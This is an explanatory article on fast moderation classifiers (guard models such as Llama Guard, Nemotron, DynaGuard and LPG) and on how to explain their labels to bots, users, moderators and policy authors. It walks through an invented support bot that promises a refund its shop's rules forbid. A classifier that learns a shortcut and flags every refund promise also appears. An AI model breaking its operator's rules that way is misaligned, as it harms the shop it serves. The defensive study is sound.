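# Explaining the labels of a fast moderation classifier that writes no reasoning trace

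## What a fast moderation classifier returns and why it gives no reasons

A moderation classifier is a model that judges whether a message or an AI system's reply breaks a policy, which is a list of rules. Its decision is called a label, usually pass or violation, sometimes with a category or rule number. Engineers who build these classifiers for chatbots also call them guard models or guardrails. Many return the label immediately and write nothing else, which is enough to block a message but gives little help to anyone who has to explain why it was blocked.

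Some classifiers check what people write to each other. Meta automatically checks posts on Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and Threads against its Community Standards and passes unclear cases to human reviewers. The games platform Roblox (2025) reported that its text filters process an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day, using separate models for different types of violation.

Other classifiers check the user's prompt before a language model receives it and the model's reply before the user sees it. NVIDIA's setup guide for its own classifier, *Deploy Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B*, sets up both checks around a main model in a single configuration file. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treats the two checks as separate tasks because users mostly ask for information and AI agents mostly supply it. For example, if a user asks how to build a weapon and the model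 refuses, only the prompt breaks the policy.

### An invented example

Take an invented shop whose support bot works under three rules:

1. No medical advice.
2. No promise of a refund on orders older than 60 days.
3. No sharing of another customer's details.

In June the bot writes to a customer, "Your order is from March, but I'll refund it today." A classifier checks the reply against the policy and returns only the label "violation" and a score of 0.94.

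Anyone who has read the policy can see that the bot broke rule 2, because even an order from March 31 is 62 days old on June 1. The classifier's output includes none of this reasoning. Its score of 0.94 is the probability it assigns to the violation label. The score does not measure how serious the breach is or identify the rule broken, so a leaked home address or a tip about doses could also score 0.94. The operator sets a threshold above which the system blocks a message or sends it to a person. In the guide to its moderation service, OpenAI tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions, and warns that custom policies built on the scores may need recalibration as the underlying model changes.

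### Two ways to get a label quickly

One common design is the encoder. It reads the whole text in one pass, relating every word to every other, and turns it into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A small output layer called a head then converts the vector into a score for each possible label. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, puts this in two lines:

h = Enc(x)

ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾ = arg max (Wₖ h)

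Here x is the text, h its vector, Wₖ the weights of head k, and "arg max" means taking the label with the highest score. Na's own encoder, LeanGuard, has 395 million parameters and three heads: one for whether the request is harmful, one for whether the AI complied or refused, and one for whether the reply is harmful. Na trained it without using reasons, adjusting the weights to reduce the error between each head's output and the correct label.

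Such heads fix the questions in advance. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) puts the questions in the input instead, so an operator can choose among the supported ones at run time. The task names and their candidate labels go before the message, with a marker in front of each label. After a single pass through the encoder, a small network computes each label's score from the vector at its marker. One pass can cover the safety of the prompt and of the reply, 14 kinds of harm, and 11 jailbreak strategies, which are ways of tricking a model past its safeguards.

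The other common design is generative. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the developers train it so that the first token is the label. Llama Guard works this way. Its input contains numbered categories of violation with descriptions, then the conversation, then instructions on the output format. Its first output token is "safe" or "unsafe", and the score is the probability of that token. If the token is "unsafe", a second line lists the categories. In Alibaba-AAIG's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the first token is the risk category, and the system treats a text as unsafe only if the probability of that category reaches a threshold. The operator can set a separate threshold for each category. The developers used 0.8 for replies in their tests, a threshold that the shop's refund message would reach.

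How a classifier gets its policy may matter more for explaining its labels than whether it is an encoder or a generator. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which people label thousands of examples under a written policy and the classifier learns from those examples without ever receiving the policy. It has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common. If the shop had trained its classifier this way on old chats, the model would have learned the 60-day limit only as a pattern in past refund conversations and would have no rule text to cite. Llama Guard and similar models receive the rules with every message. The shop's classifier does too, so the wording of rule 2 is at least available to it.

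### Direct inference and reasoning

A generative classifier can also write before it labels. In reasoning mode it first produces a reasoning trace, text that works through the case, and gives the label afterwards. In direct-inference mode it gives the label immediately. Na writes the reasoning version as

P(r, y | x) = P(r₁ | x) · P(r₂ | x, r₁) · … · P(y | x, r)

where r is the trace, made up of the tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, and y is the label. The last factor is the one to look at: the model computes the label from the message and the trace together. Direct inference has only P(y | x), the label given the message.

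NVIDIA's *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* offers both modes in one model of four billion parameters. It takes a user's prompt, an AI's reply and a policy in plain text, and a short switch at the end of the input selects the mode. In NVIDIA's worked example a user asks how to shoplift without getting caught, and the assistant refuses. With reasoning off, the entire output is two lines:

- Prompt harm: harmful
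- Response harm: unharmful

With reasoning on, the classifier writes a two-sentence trace before the same two lines. The trace assigns the request to category S21, illegal activity, because the user wants guidance on theft, and labels the reply harmless because the assistant refused and offered an ethical alternative. The fast output names none of the 22 categories in this example's policy.

One model can label messages with or without a reasoning trace if it is trained on both kinds of example. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), the paper behind Nemotron, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien split the training examples at random. Half carried a trace and half carried only the label, and a marker at the start of each example indicated the mode. If an operator wants the reasons for a fast label and runs the message again with reasoning on, the model makes a new decision. The second label can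 differ from the first, and even when the two agree, the model produced the trace only in the second run.

Operators favour direct inference because they must check a great many messages while people wait. Reasoning takes too much time and computing power to apply easily to all the content on a platform, as OpenAI found with its own classifiers.

### Why no reasons come out

A fast classifier does a good deal of computation between receiving a message and returning a label. The vectors it produces along the way make up its internal state, which contains whatever led to the label. But the state consists of numbers, and training on labels alone doesn't teach the model to describe them in words.

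The output format has no field for reasons either. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists what its moderation model returns: an overall flag, a flag and a score for each category, and, where relevant, whether text or image triggered the category. The categories narrow down the possible reasons, and an "illicit" flag on a question about shoplifting needs little further explanation. But none of the 13 categories concerns refunds, so they would not help the shop, and even a matching category can leave a developer unsure why the content was flagged. OpenAI notes that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, and the output does not distinguish that flag from any other.

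A bare label also hides mistakes in how the classifier works. *YuFeng-XGuard* argues that with classification-based guards in general, it is hard to tell from labels and scores alone whether a prediction reflects recognition of a risk or a spurious correlation, a pattern that happened to accompany violations in the training data. OpenAI acknowledges that its moderation models may be biased towards certain demographic attributes. To reduce the problem, its developers added made-up sentences to the training data saying that some subject "is selfish" or "foolish". These sentences were hateful when the subject was a demographic group and safe when it was an object such as a black blanket. This helped to some degree. Where the bias remains, the classifier may label a message "hate" more because it names a group than because of what it says about that group, and the label doesn't show which was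 the case.

### Plausible is not the same as faithful

An actionable explanation tells its reader what to change, check or contest, which "Violation, 0.94" does not. If the explanation is instead "Rule 2: the bot promised a refund on an order from March, which is more than 60 days old", the bot's developer can look at how the bot handles order dates, and a manager who thinks the label is wrong can look up the order.

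But anyone could have written that sentence from the policy and the message, without using the classifier. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that are easily confused. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision.

Suppose the shop's classifier has learned a shortcut and flags any promise of a refund, regardless of the order date. The explanation above then describes the message correctly but doesn't give the classifier's reason for flagging it. A developer who believes the explanation will improve how the bot handles dates. A week later the bot writes, "Your order is from last Tuesday, so I'll refund it today." The rules allow this message, but the classifier still blocks it. The developer had no reason to doubt the explanation, so they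 spent a week working on the bot when the fault was in the classifier.

Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when a decision has serious consequences. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They see a particular risk in systems where a separate component learns to write explanations from human-written examples. Such training favours convincing text but does nothing to ensure that it is faithful.

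Careful reading can't establish whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. Better performance by users doesn't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. An operator could reasonably want such a tool for reviewers, but it couldn't explain why the classifier had flagged a refund.

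A classifier's accuracy does not show that an explanation of its labels is faithful, and neither does the explanation's usefulness. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) changed how they trained a classifier of human-rights judgments to try to make it fairer. It classified about as well as before, but the words that a standard explanation method picked out as most important became worse at reproducing the classifier's predictions on their own in all five repetitions of the training.

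Perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, because an explanation simplifies what the model did and so loses something that will matter on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call for judging how faithful a method is for a particular task and kind of input. The shop would then ask whether explanations of refund labels are reliable enough to act on, even if the same method does badly on medical advice.

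### What could be added to the label

Every message needs a label, but few labels ever need an explanation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, start from this mismatch and keep the writing of explanations out of routine classification, leaving it for audits. For the refund message, an operator could add any of four things to "violation, 0.94":

- A rule number, as in "violation, rule 2". Llama Guard's second line does something similar with its category codes.
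- Marked words in the message, known as an evidence span. Here they might be "from March" and "I'll refund it".
- A sentence that the classifier writes after it has given the label, or label-first explanation. *YuFeng-XGuard* can stop after its first token or, if a reviewer wants more, carry on and write out a justification.
- Text decoded from the internal state. A separately trained component, the explanation decoder, turns the classifier's vectors into readable sentences. The decoder that Liu and colleagues built is a small language model that receives the text of the conversation along with the vectors, so some of what it writes may come from the conversation alone.

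## Who reads the explanation and what helps them act

The explanation an operator should add to "violation, 0.94" depends on who will read it. The shop's bot can rewrite its reply. A person whose post the shop has removed can correct it or appeal, and a moderator has to decide whether the label is right. The policy writer can reword rule 2 before the classifier applies it again, though that won't help this customer.

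An explanation for any of the four readers might include the rule, the words that broke it, a remedy, how certain the label is, or a way to appeal, but none of them needs all five.

### An AI model that will rewrite its reply

After blocking a reply, the shop can show the customer a standard refusal or send the reply back to the bot for another attempt. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier designed to support the second option. It applies a policy the operator writes and can explain a violation in plain text so that the bot can correct itself. The work was motivated partly by a case like the shop's, in which Air Canada was legally responsible for refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake.

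To correct its reply, a model needs to know which rule it broke and which words broke it. It also helps to specify which parts to keep, because a model that tries again may change things that were right. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4.1-mini was instructed to avoid certain words, including "detailed" and "accurate", unless the user mentioned OpenAI. The user hadn't, and the first reply contained both words. DynaGuard's explanation identified the rule, quoted the two words and confirmed that the reply complied with the other two rules. The next prompt included this explanation and asked for minimal changes, and GPT-4.1-mini produced a reply that followed the rules.

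The shop could send its bot something similar:

> Your reply breaks rule 2, which forbids promising a refund on an order more than 60 days old. You wrote "I'll refund it today" about an order "from March". First check the date in the order record, and correct it if it is wrong. Then remove the promise and explain that the order is past the refund limit.

The shop has to supply the remedy in the third sentence, because Rule 2 forbids a promise but gives no alternative. A classifier that made up its own alternative might suggest store credit, which the shop may not offer. The bot doesn't need the score or a route of appeal, since the classifier will check the new reply anyway.

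Hoover and colleagues tested this kind of feedback on IFEval, a benchmark that measures whether a model follows instructions, such as to answer in a bulleted list. A small language model, Ministral-8B, attempted 541 tasks. DynaGuard received each task's instructions as its policy and checked the answer against them. Whenever it found a violation, it wrote an explanation, and Ministral-8B tried again.

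Ministral-8B failed 232 tasks at the first attempt. DynaGuard caught 157 of these failures and missed 75, and it also flagged 43 of the 309 correct answers. Its explanations led to 32 corrections, about one for every five failures it caught. Bulleted lists improved the most, while Ministral-8B fixed none of the JSON formatting errors. Reported overall accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. Calculated from the counts, the rise is slightly smaller, from 57.1% (309 correct answers) to 63.0% (341). The 63.0% assumes that Ministral-8B spoiled none of the 43 flagged correct answers when it rewrote them.

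It is hard to know how much of this gain came from the explanations, because no condition in the experiment told Ministral-8B only that it had failed, or gave it only the number of the instruction it had broken. A language model's answers vary between attempts, so some of the 32 corrections might have come from a second try alone. Others might have needed only a reminder of the instruction, which Ministral-8B already had. An experiment could separate these effects by returning the same 157 answers with a bare request to try again, with the word "failed", with the number of the broken instruction, and with the full explanation.

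Three other classifiers used in DynaGuard's place left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower, between 56.7% and 57.3%. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations either, because the classifiers also differed in how well they could detect failures under unfamiliar policies.

DynaGuard can give a fast label and then explain it, or write a reasoning trace before giving a slower label. The paper does not specify which mode DynaGuard used on IFEval, though its introduction to the results credits an "interpretable reasoning trace". If the explanations were traces, the test provides little evidence about explanations written after a fast label, as in direct-inference mode.

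A correct but unfaithful explanation may not help the bot write a reply that passes. If the shop's classifier flags every promise of a refund, it will still block a new reply that promises one, even if the bot has corrected the order date and obeyed rule 2.

### The person behind a removed post

Suppose the shop also lets outside sellers answer questions on its product pages under the same three rules, and a seller posts the same sentence. The classifier gives it the same label and the system removes it. Like the bot, the seller needs the rule and the words that triggered the label. The seller also needs to know how to dispute the decision, because they may have a good reason to.

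In interviews for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), participants said that platforms often leave out even the basic information. One thought that users who break a policy are "not being told what the problem is". Several said platforms believe that openness would help bad actors. That is a reason to limit detail, but hardly a reason to withhold the rule from an honest seller.

Much of the research on whether explanations change people's behaviour comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators often post a public comment explaining a removal. A 2019 study by Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert examined what users did after receiving such comments. Zhou, Young and colleagues cite it in *Who, Why, and How* (2026) as evidence that explanations can encourage people to keep taking part, but add that it remains unclear whether those people had accepted the rules or learned to get around them. *Throwaway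 Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) cites earlier research in which explanations made later violations less likely. *3D4ALL* (2021), a paper about moderating 3D designs, cites a finding that users are more likely to consider a removal fair if they know the guidelines or receive an explanation.

Zhou and colleagues then asked which explanations work best. They collected 11.8 million removal explanations that 9.3 million Reddit users received between 2021 and 2025, and compared each user's activity before and after. They estimated the probability of two bad outcomes. One was self-censorship, an unusually steep drop in posting. The other was resistance, an unusually high rate of further removals. Compliance meant avoiding both:

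P(compliance) = (1 − P(self-censorship)) × (1 − P(resistance))

Average compliance was 0.045 higher after an explanation from a bot than after one from a moderator's personal account, and 0.078 higher than after one from a shared "modteam" account. Bot explanations also led to the least self-censorship. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people see an automated message as the routine application of a rule, whereas a message from a person can feel like a judgment of them. If so, an operator loses little by telling users that software made the decision.

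Users also tended to resist less when messages explained causes, and more when messages were longer and more elaborate. The link between length and resistance was nearly five times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account problems, such as having too little karma, Reddit's measure of a user's standing. When someone had broken a formatting rule, the use of logical connectives, a sign of step-by-step reasoning, was associated with less resistance. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that reasoned explanations work when a rule is clear and the user can fix the problem. Rule 2 seems to fit that description, so the seller should get the reason in a sentence or two.

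These are associations, and other differences between the cases could account for some of them. More than half of the bots' explanations concerned account problems, compared with about 15% of those from personal accounts. The bots' advantage persisted within every type of violation, but moderators may have dealt with the harder cases, and they may write more to someone who is already arguing. The study also could not show that an explanation is better than none, because everyone in it received one.

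### What European law requires

In the European Union the seller has a legal right to reasons. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act obliges hosting services, meaning services that store content for their users, to send a "statement of reasons" when they restrict content as illegal or contrary to their terms. It covers removal, demotion in rankings, suspended payments and suspended accounts. According to the compliance firm's copy of the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the statement must contain at least:

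- the restriction imposed and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long;
- the facts and circumstances that the provider relied on, including, where relevant, whether someone had reported the content;
- where applicable, the use of automated means, both in finding the content and in taking the decision;
- the law or the contractual term that the content is supposed to have broken, and why it falls under it;
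- the ways to challenge the decision, such as an internal complaint, out-of-court settlement or a court case.

The provider must send the statement by the date the restriction takes effect, if it has the user's contact details. Deceptive high-volume commercial content, which would include much spam, is exempt. The wording must be "clear and easily comprehensible and as precise and specific as reasonably possible".

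A rule number alone would fall short of this, because the provider has to explain why the content breaks the rule. A score is not on the list, and 0.94 would not help the seller to appeal. The shop's notice might read:

> We removed your answer to a customer because it breaks rule 2 of our seller terms, which forbids promising a refund on an order more than 60 days old. You wrote "I'll refund it today" about an order from March. Nobody had reported the post. Our software found and removed it, and no person reviewed it first. The removal is permanent and applies in all countries. You can post a new answer without the promise. If you think we are wrong, for example because the order is more recent, you can use the link below to ask a member of staff to review the decision. You can also go to an out-of-court dispute body or to court.

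The requirement to give the facts that the provider "relied on" is awkward for an operator that writes its explanations after the label. If the classifier flags every refund promise, a notice that cites the order date gives the seller a fact that played no part in the decision. When a moderator reviews the case before the removal, the operator can give the moderator's reasons instead.

### What platforms file

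*Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes the statement of reasons as the most developed existing record with prescribed content for individual decisions. Online platforms must also submit their statements, without personal data, to the European Commission's public database, so researchers can check how platforms fill them in.

Many platforms give very little explanation. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) reviews the research. Kaushal and colleagues estimated in 2024 that over 99.8% of statements cite a breach of the platform's own terms rather than a law. The particular term is therefore important, but the same researchers found that the free-text explanations were often formulaic. A later study found that platforms seldom used the optional fields for further detail. Nearly half of the platforms in one study gave no meaningful information beyond the mandatory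 category.

Some researchers have tried to supply the missing detail by using language models to match a statement to the relevant clause of the platform's terms. Eßer and Spanakis did this for TikTok and, after annotating 100 statements by hand, concluded that both the statements and the clauses were frequently broad. Such matching could help a user find the rule, but it can only suggest which clause fits the statement, and the platform may have relied on a different one.

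Platforms' disclosures about automation are also unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analysed 630 million statements that eight large platforms filed for the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their periodic transparency reports but marked none of their individual statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as non-automated although it had acted almost instantly. TikTok, by contrast, marked most of its decisions as fully automated.

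The database excludes the moderated posts, so the notices that users receive may contain more than the entries do. Still, an operator with a fast classifier could easily do better at telling users whether a person saw the case before the removal. Its system already records this and can insert the matching sentence into the notice without using a model to write it.

### A human moderator reviewing the case

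A moderator who reviews the refund message has to check the classifier's work, often in a few seconds. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) measured whether explanations speed this up. In the study, 25 professional moderators from Snapchat, none new to the job, judged 2,400 posts, most of them hateful. Of these posts, 800 came with no explanation, 800 with the text of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tagged words. In a post that compared immigrants to parasites, for example, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and the comparison as dehumanising. The researchers varied the order of the three conditions and which posts appeared in each.

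The rule text made no measurable difference to speed, with an estimated effect of 0.02 seconds per post and a margin of 0.32 seconds either way. The tags saved 1.34 seconds of an average 18.14, or 7.4%, without a significant change in accuracy. Over 10,000 posts, that would save nearly four hours out of fifty. With tags, 36% of the moderators became significantly faster and 12% became slower. All of the slower ones had seen the tagged posts first, before they had got used to the material.

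Afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the tags. When they had the rule text, 80% looked at it only when in doubt and 12% ignored it, which is understandable because they already knew the policy. A moderator who works for several shops, each with its own refund rules, might well need the text of rule 2. Calabrese and colleagues expected explanations to make more difference to people who had recently learned a policy.

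Human annotators, not a classifier, produced the tags. The best available model scored only 53% on F1, a measure that combines missed and mistaken answers, and the researchers feared that so many errors would hide any benefit of correct explanations. They deliberately included some errors, so 10% of the posts broke no rule and another 10% came with a wrong explanation. The saving of 1.34 seconds is therefore an estimate for explanations that are mostly right. Because the tags did not explain any model's decision, the saving also shows that tags can help a moderator without being faithful to a model.

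Wrong explanations did not significantly reduce these professionals' accuracy, but other people may be easier to mislead. Calabrese and colleagues cite research in which wrong explanations could change crowdworkers' minds about whether a post was hateful.

Sometimes the marked words are not enough to judge a message. *CST* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the reply "I agree.", which may support excluding someone from a group or support a person who objects to it. The system it describes picks out risky messages from a discussion, groups related ones and links each to its place in the original thread. In a user study, reviewers took at least 27.3% less time with this display than with a reference display that held the same amount to read. They made the right decision in at least 94.7% of cases and found the source of a message in at least 97.3%. The paper does not give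 the number of reviewers, and the tasks were controlled, without the workload of live moderation. The display contained no reasons for the scores. Its advantage came from helping reviewers find and check the original messages. An operator can give reviewers the same help with a flagged message without having the classifier write anything.

For the refund message, the shop's moderator could see:

> Violation, score 0.94. Cited rule: 2, refund promises.
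> "from March": order date
> "I'll refund it today": promise of a refund
> To check: order record (link), full conversation (link)

The link to the order record may be the most useful item, because the whole case depends on a date that the bot could have got wrong. The score can help a moderator decide which cases to open first, but it doesn't mean 94% confidence that rule 2 is the right rule or that the right words are marked. If the seller has appealed, the moderator also needs the seller's argument next to the explanation of the label.

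### The author of the policy

The author of rule 2 wants to know whether its wording leads to the right labels. One case seldom settles that, so the author needs the individual explanation together with what happened in similar cases:

> The classifier flagged this reply under rule 2, "No promise of a refund on orders older than 60 days." The marked words are "from March" and "I'll refund it today". The rule is unclear about whether the 60 days run from the order or from delivery. This month the classifier flagged 40 replies under rule 2. Moderators reversed nine of those flags, eight of them because the parcel had arrived late.

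With this note, the policy author can add "counted from delivery" to the rule. The note is useful only if the classifier was applying the 60-day limit, because rewording the rule cannot fix a classifier that flags every refund promise. The policy author therefore needs an explanation that is faithful to how the classifier reached its label, though a moderator can get by with one that is merely correct.

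Hoover and colleagues say that one purpose of DynaGuard's explanations is to help engineers refine their policies. But they tested only the explanations' effect on another model and left the effect on people to future work.

The way Hoover and colleagues built their training data suggests what to report to a rule's author. They had GPT-4o judge each conversation against one rule at a time and rate how ambiguous the rule was in that conversation, with 10 as the maximum. One example in the prompt uses a rule about offering to bring an enterprise customer's account manager into the chat. The user has written only that they have a question, so the example gives the rule a 10 because nothing shows what kind of customer they are. A rating like this, reported with the missing fact, would have drawn attention to the delivery date in rule 2. Hoover and colleagues could drop ambiguous policies from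 their data, but an operator usually has to keep the rule and reword it.

An author can also learn from the kinds of rule that a classifier handles badly. On a deliberately difficult test set, the largest version of DynaGuard was wrong in 60.7% of the cases designed around multi-clause rules and 53.4% of those that required counting, but in only 1.4% of those with industry-specific policies. Rule 2 requires the classifier to work out an order's age. The shop could avoid the risk by having ordinary software calculate the age and add "order age: 75 days" to the classifier's input.

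Even a correct explanation is less informative when rules overlap. Ranucci and colleagues found such overlap in the European database, where a platform must choose one of 17 categories for each decision. The catch-all category, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", lists age restrictions as a sub-category, but the category for the protection of minors also covers them. Anything a platform's terms prohibit also fits the catch-all, so the platform can often choose between two accurate categories. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 sort passages from 447 policy documents into the 17 categories, it chose the catch-all most often. This result is weaker evidence than the overlap in the published categories, because a human annotator agreed with fewer than a third of the model's choices in a sample of 75 passages.

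The shop would create the same problem if it added a fourth rule, "No promises that go against company policy." The refund message would break both rules. An explanation that cited only rule 4 would be accurate, but the bot, the seller and the moderator would have to find the 60-day limit themselves.

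## Making the label name the rule that was broken

The cheapest way to explain a label is to have the classifier return a rule number with it. Ordinary software then looks the number up in a table of messages that a person wrote in advance. The classifier generates only a few extra tokens, and nobody has to check new text for every case. The shop's table for its bot might be:

| Rule | Message | Remedy |
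|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flagged under rule 1, which forbids medical advice. | Remove the advice and suggest asking a doctor or pharmacist. |
| 2 | Flagged under rule 2, which forbids promising a refund on an order more than 60 days old. | Check the date in the order record. If the order is past the limit, remove the promise and explain the limit. |
| 3 | Flagged under rule 3, which forbids sharing another customer's details. | Remove every detail that doesn't belong to this customer. |

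When the classifier returns "violation, rule 2" for the refund message, the software sends the bot the second row, including the shop's own remedy.

The messages begin "Flagged under rule 2" because "You promised a refund on an old order" would state a fact that the classifier hasn't established. If the classifier wrongly flags a refund on last Tuesday's order, "Flagged under rule 2" is still true, and the bot can find the mistake when it follows the remedy and checks the order record.

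### What current classifiers return

Many classifiers name a category from a fixed list of harms instead of a rule from the operator's own policy. Llama Guard, for example, outputs "unsafe" and then a category code. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) expresses this second step as P(category | message, "unsafe"), meaning the model picks the category after the label. The score for "unsafe" therefore does not measure confidence in the category code.

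An operator can't safely swap its own rules into such a list. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) put regulatory text in a slot meant for one of Llama Guard 3's 14 fixed categories. The model judged 51.1% of the cases correctly, barely better than chance, while four general-purpose models scored 90.3% to 91.9% on the same cases.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a severity level. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), the generative version returns a label of safe, controversial or unsafe, a harm category and, for replies, whether the AI refused. The operator chooses between a strict mode, which counts controversial cases as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). In *YuFeng-XGuard*'s tests, the better mode depended on the prompts. The largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 81.3% in loose mode and 63.7% in strict mode on one set, but 72.7% and 86.6% on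 another. A moderator who sees "controversial" knows that the answer may depend on the policy, but not what is in dispute.

GLiGuard gives each harm category its own score between 0 and 1 and returns every category that reaches 0.5, so it can report more than one kind of harm at once. In its default setup, any harmful category also overrides a "safe" label. Zaratiana and colleagues found that this override raised F1 from 95.8% to 99.0% on a benchmark of harmful prompts but lowered it from 73.0% to 69.0% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. When the override changes a label, the category is the reason for the new label, but we still don't know what led GLiGuard to choose that category. GPT-4.1 assigned the categories in the training data. They are less well tested than the safe and unsafe labels, because the main benchmarks checked only whether GLiGuard could tell harmful text from harmless.

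The first token YuFeng-XGuard writes is either a code for safe text or one of 28 risk codes, such as "med" for medicine. That token also supplies the score. Operators can add a category under a single letter, so the shop could define "a" as a promise to refund an order older than 60 days. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports an F1 of 0.91 on a test with rules added for an online marketplace, compared with 0.92 for a general model of the same size that reasoned first.

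### How LPG learns to name a rule

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) trained Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG) to output "safe", "unsafe, policy 2" or, when several rules apply, "unsafe, policy 2, 3". The numbers are positions in the operator's list of rules, which accompanies the message.

Li and colleagues had tested other classifiers and concluded that their labels often didn't depend on the particular rule a message broke. Requiring the rule's number makes the training stricter. If a model answers "unsafe, policy 3" to the refund message, its label is right but its output counts as an error, and training pushes it towards rule 2. The number also lets an operator check which rule the classifier cited. Li and colleagues gave each of about 40,000 training examples a newly drawn and shuffled list of rules to prevent LPG from memorising their positions.

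Working out which rule applies takes some analysis, and writing that analysis is slow. The training examples contain a written version in three stages:

1. What the user or bot is really trying to do, including any purpose hidden behind role-play or a hypothetical question.
2. Which rules are relevant, and whether the text breaks them.
3. The label and the rule numbers.

A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote these analyses after receiving the correct answer, so they justify a known label.

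At run time LPG replaces the first two stages with ten latent tokens, four for intent and six for policy. A language model normally turns its internal state into a word and then takes that word as its next input. LPG skips the word:

eₜ₊₁ = Proj(hₜ)

Here hₜ is the vector from the model's top layer at step t, and Proj is a small network that converts it into the next input, eₜ₊₁. After ten such steps, the model switches to ordinary text and outputs the label. A latent token is a vector, so a moderator can't read it.

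The training has to make those ten vectors do the work of a paragraph. It minimises a weighted sum of four errors, or losses:

L = 2·L(label) + 10·L(match) + 1·L(written) + 0.5·L(summary)

- L(label) is the error in the output text, such as "policy 3" where the answer is "policy 2".
- L(match) is the difference between the model's internal state after the latent tokens and its state after the full written analysis. The comparison falls mainly at the point where the label begins, with a smaller contribution from the end of each stage.
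- L(written) is the error when the model produces the whole written analysis in a separate exercise, which keeps it from losing that ability.
- L(summary) is the error when the model reconstructs a short summary of the intent from the first four latent tokens, and of the relevant rules from the other six.

Without the matching at the start of the label, accuracy fell by nearly 20 percentage points. Once training ends, Li and colleagues discard the components that feed the summary task, so the finished classifier returns the rule numbers but no summary.

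They compared LPG with other classifiers on two sets of policy cases. One was GuardSet-X. The other was DynaBench, the test set published with DynaGuard, which they made harder by shuffling rules and sometimes removing the broken one. The averages were:

| Classifier | Correct labels | Time per message |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard, 4 billion parameters | 70.2% | 0.23 s |
| DynaGuard, 8 billion | 76.7% | 1.30 s |
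| Qwen3-4B with a reasoning trace | 71.1% | 8.38 s |
| LPG, 4 billion | 84.5% | 0.75 s |

LPG was about 11 times as fast as the model that wrote a trace, but only a third as fast as the smaller DynaGuard. Most of its lead comes from GuardSet-X, where it labelled 96.9% of cases correctly. On the altered DynaBench it scored 72.2%, against 71.8% for the larger DynaGuard. A version of LPG without the ten latent tokens scored 68.1% there, so the tokens added about four points. Written analysis added only another 0.9 points and took nearly five times as long.

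All these figures concern the choice between safe and unsafe. Li and colleagues don't report how often the rule number was right, although they could have counted this easily because each GuardSet-X example is tied to a single rule. The shop would need to measure this itself before relying on LPG to choose its messages.

### Putting the category before the label

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, also train with written reasoning and leave it out at run time, but their classifier has no latent tokens. It outputs three short fields in a fixed order: intent (normal, risky or attack), category (one of nine kinds of risk) and safety (safe, unsafe or borderline). The probability of the output is therefore

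P(intent | x) · P(category | x, intent) · P(safety | x, intent, category)

where x is the message. The model has already committed to an intent and a category when it computes the label, so these can influence the label. Llama Guard and LPG write "unsafe" before the code. The order doesn't prove that DT-Guard's category caused the label, because the model can still compute the label from the message alone.

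A version of the classifier trained on intent labels without written reasoning had an average F1 of 0.856. Adding a written reasoning trace to every training example lowered F1 to 0.828, apparently because the model came to depend on text it would not have at run time. Using traces mainly for borderline cases, with a mixture elsewhere, raised F1 to 0.860.

The developers then had the model judge each training example three times. When it failed all three times, they trained it again on a written correction. When it succeeded once or twice, they trained it to prefer its correct answers over its wrong ones. This raised F1 to 0.878, compared with 0.858 for a Qwen3Guard model twice the size. The paper gives no figures for speed or for the accuracy of the categories.

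None of DT-Guard's nine categories covers late refunds, but the shop could still follow its output sequence and train a classifier to write "refund promised: yes; order over 60 days: yes; rule: 2; violation". A moderator could then check each field.

### When the number leads to bad advice

Some rules are too broad for one prepared remedy. YuFeng-XGuard's "Social Ethics" category covers academic cheating and extreme selfishness, and no single instruction would fix both. If one of the shop's rules were just "Be professional", its message could do little more than repeat those words. The shop can split such a rule until each part has one remedy. This makes the policy longer, but it need not make the right rule harder to find. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier on policies of up to 100 rules. The classifier named the complete set of broken rules in 77.2% of cases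 with more than 50 rules, about the same as its overall rate of 77.1%.

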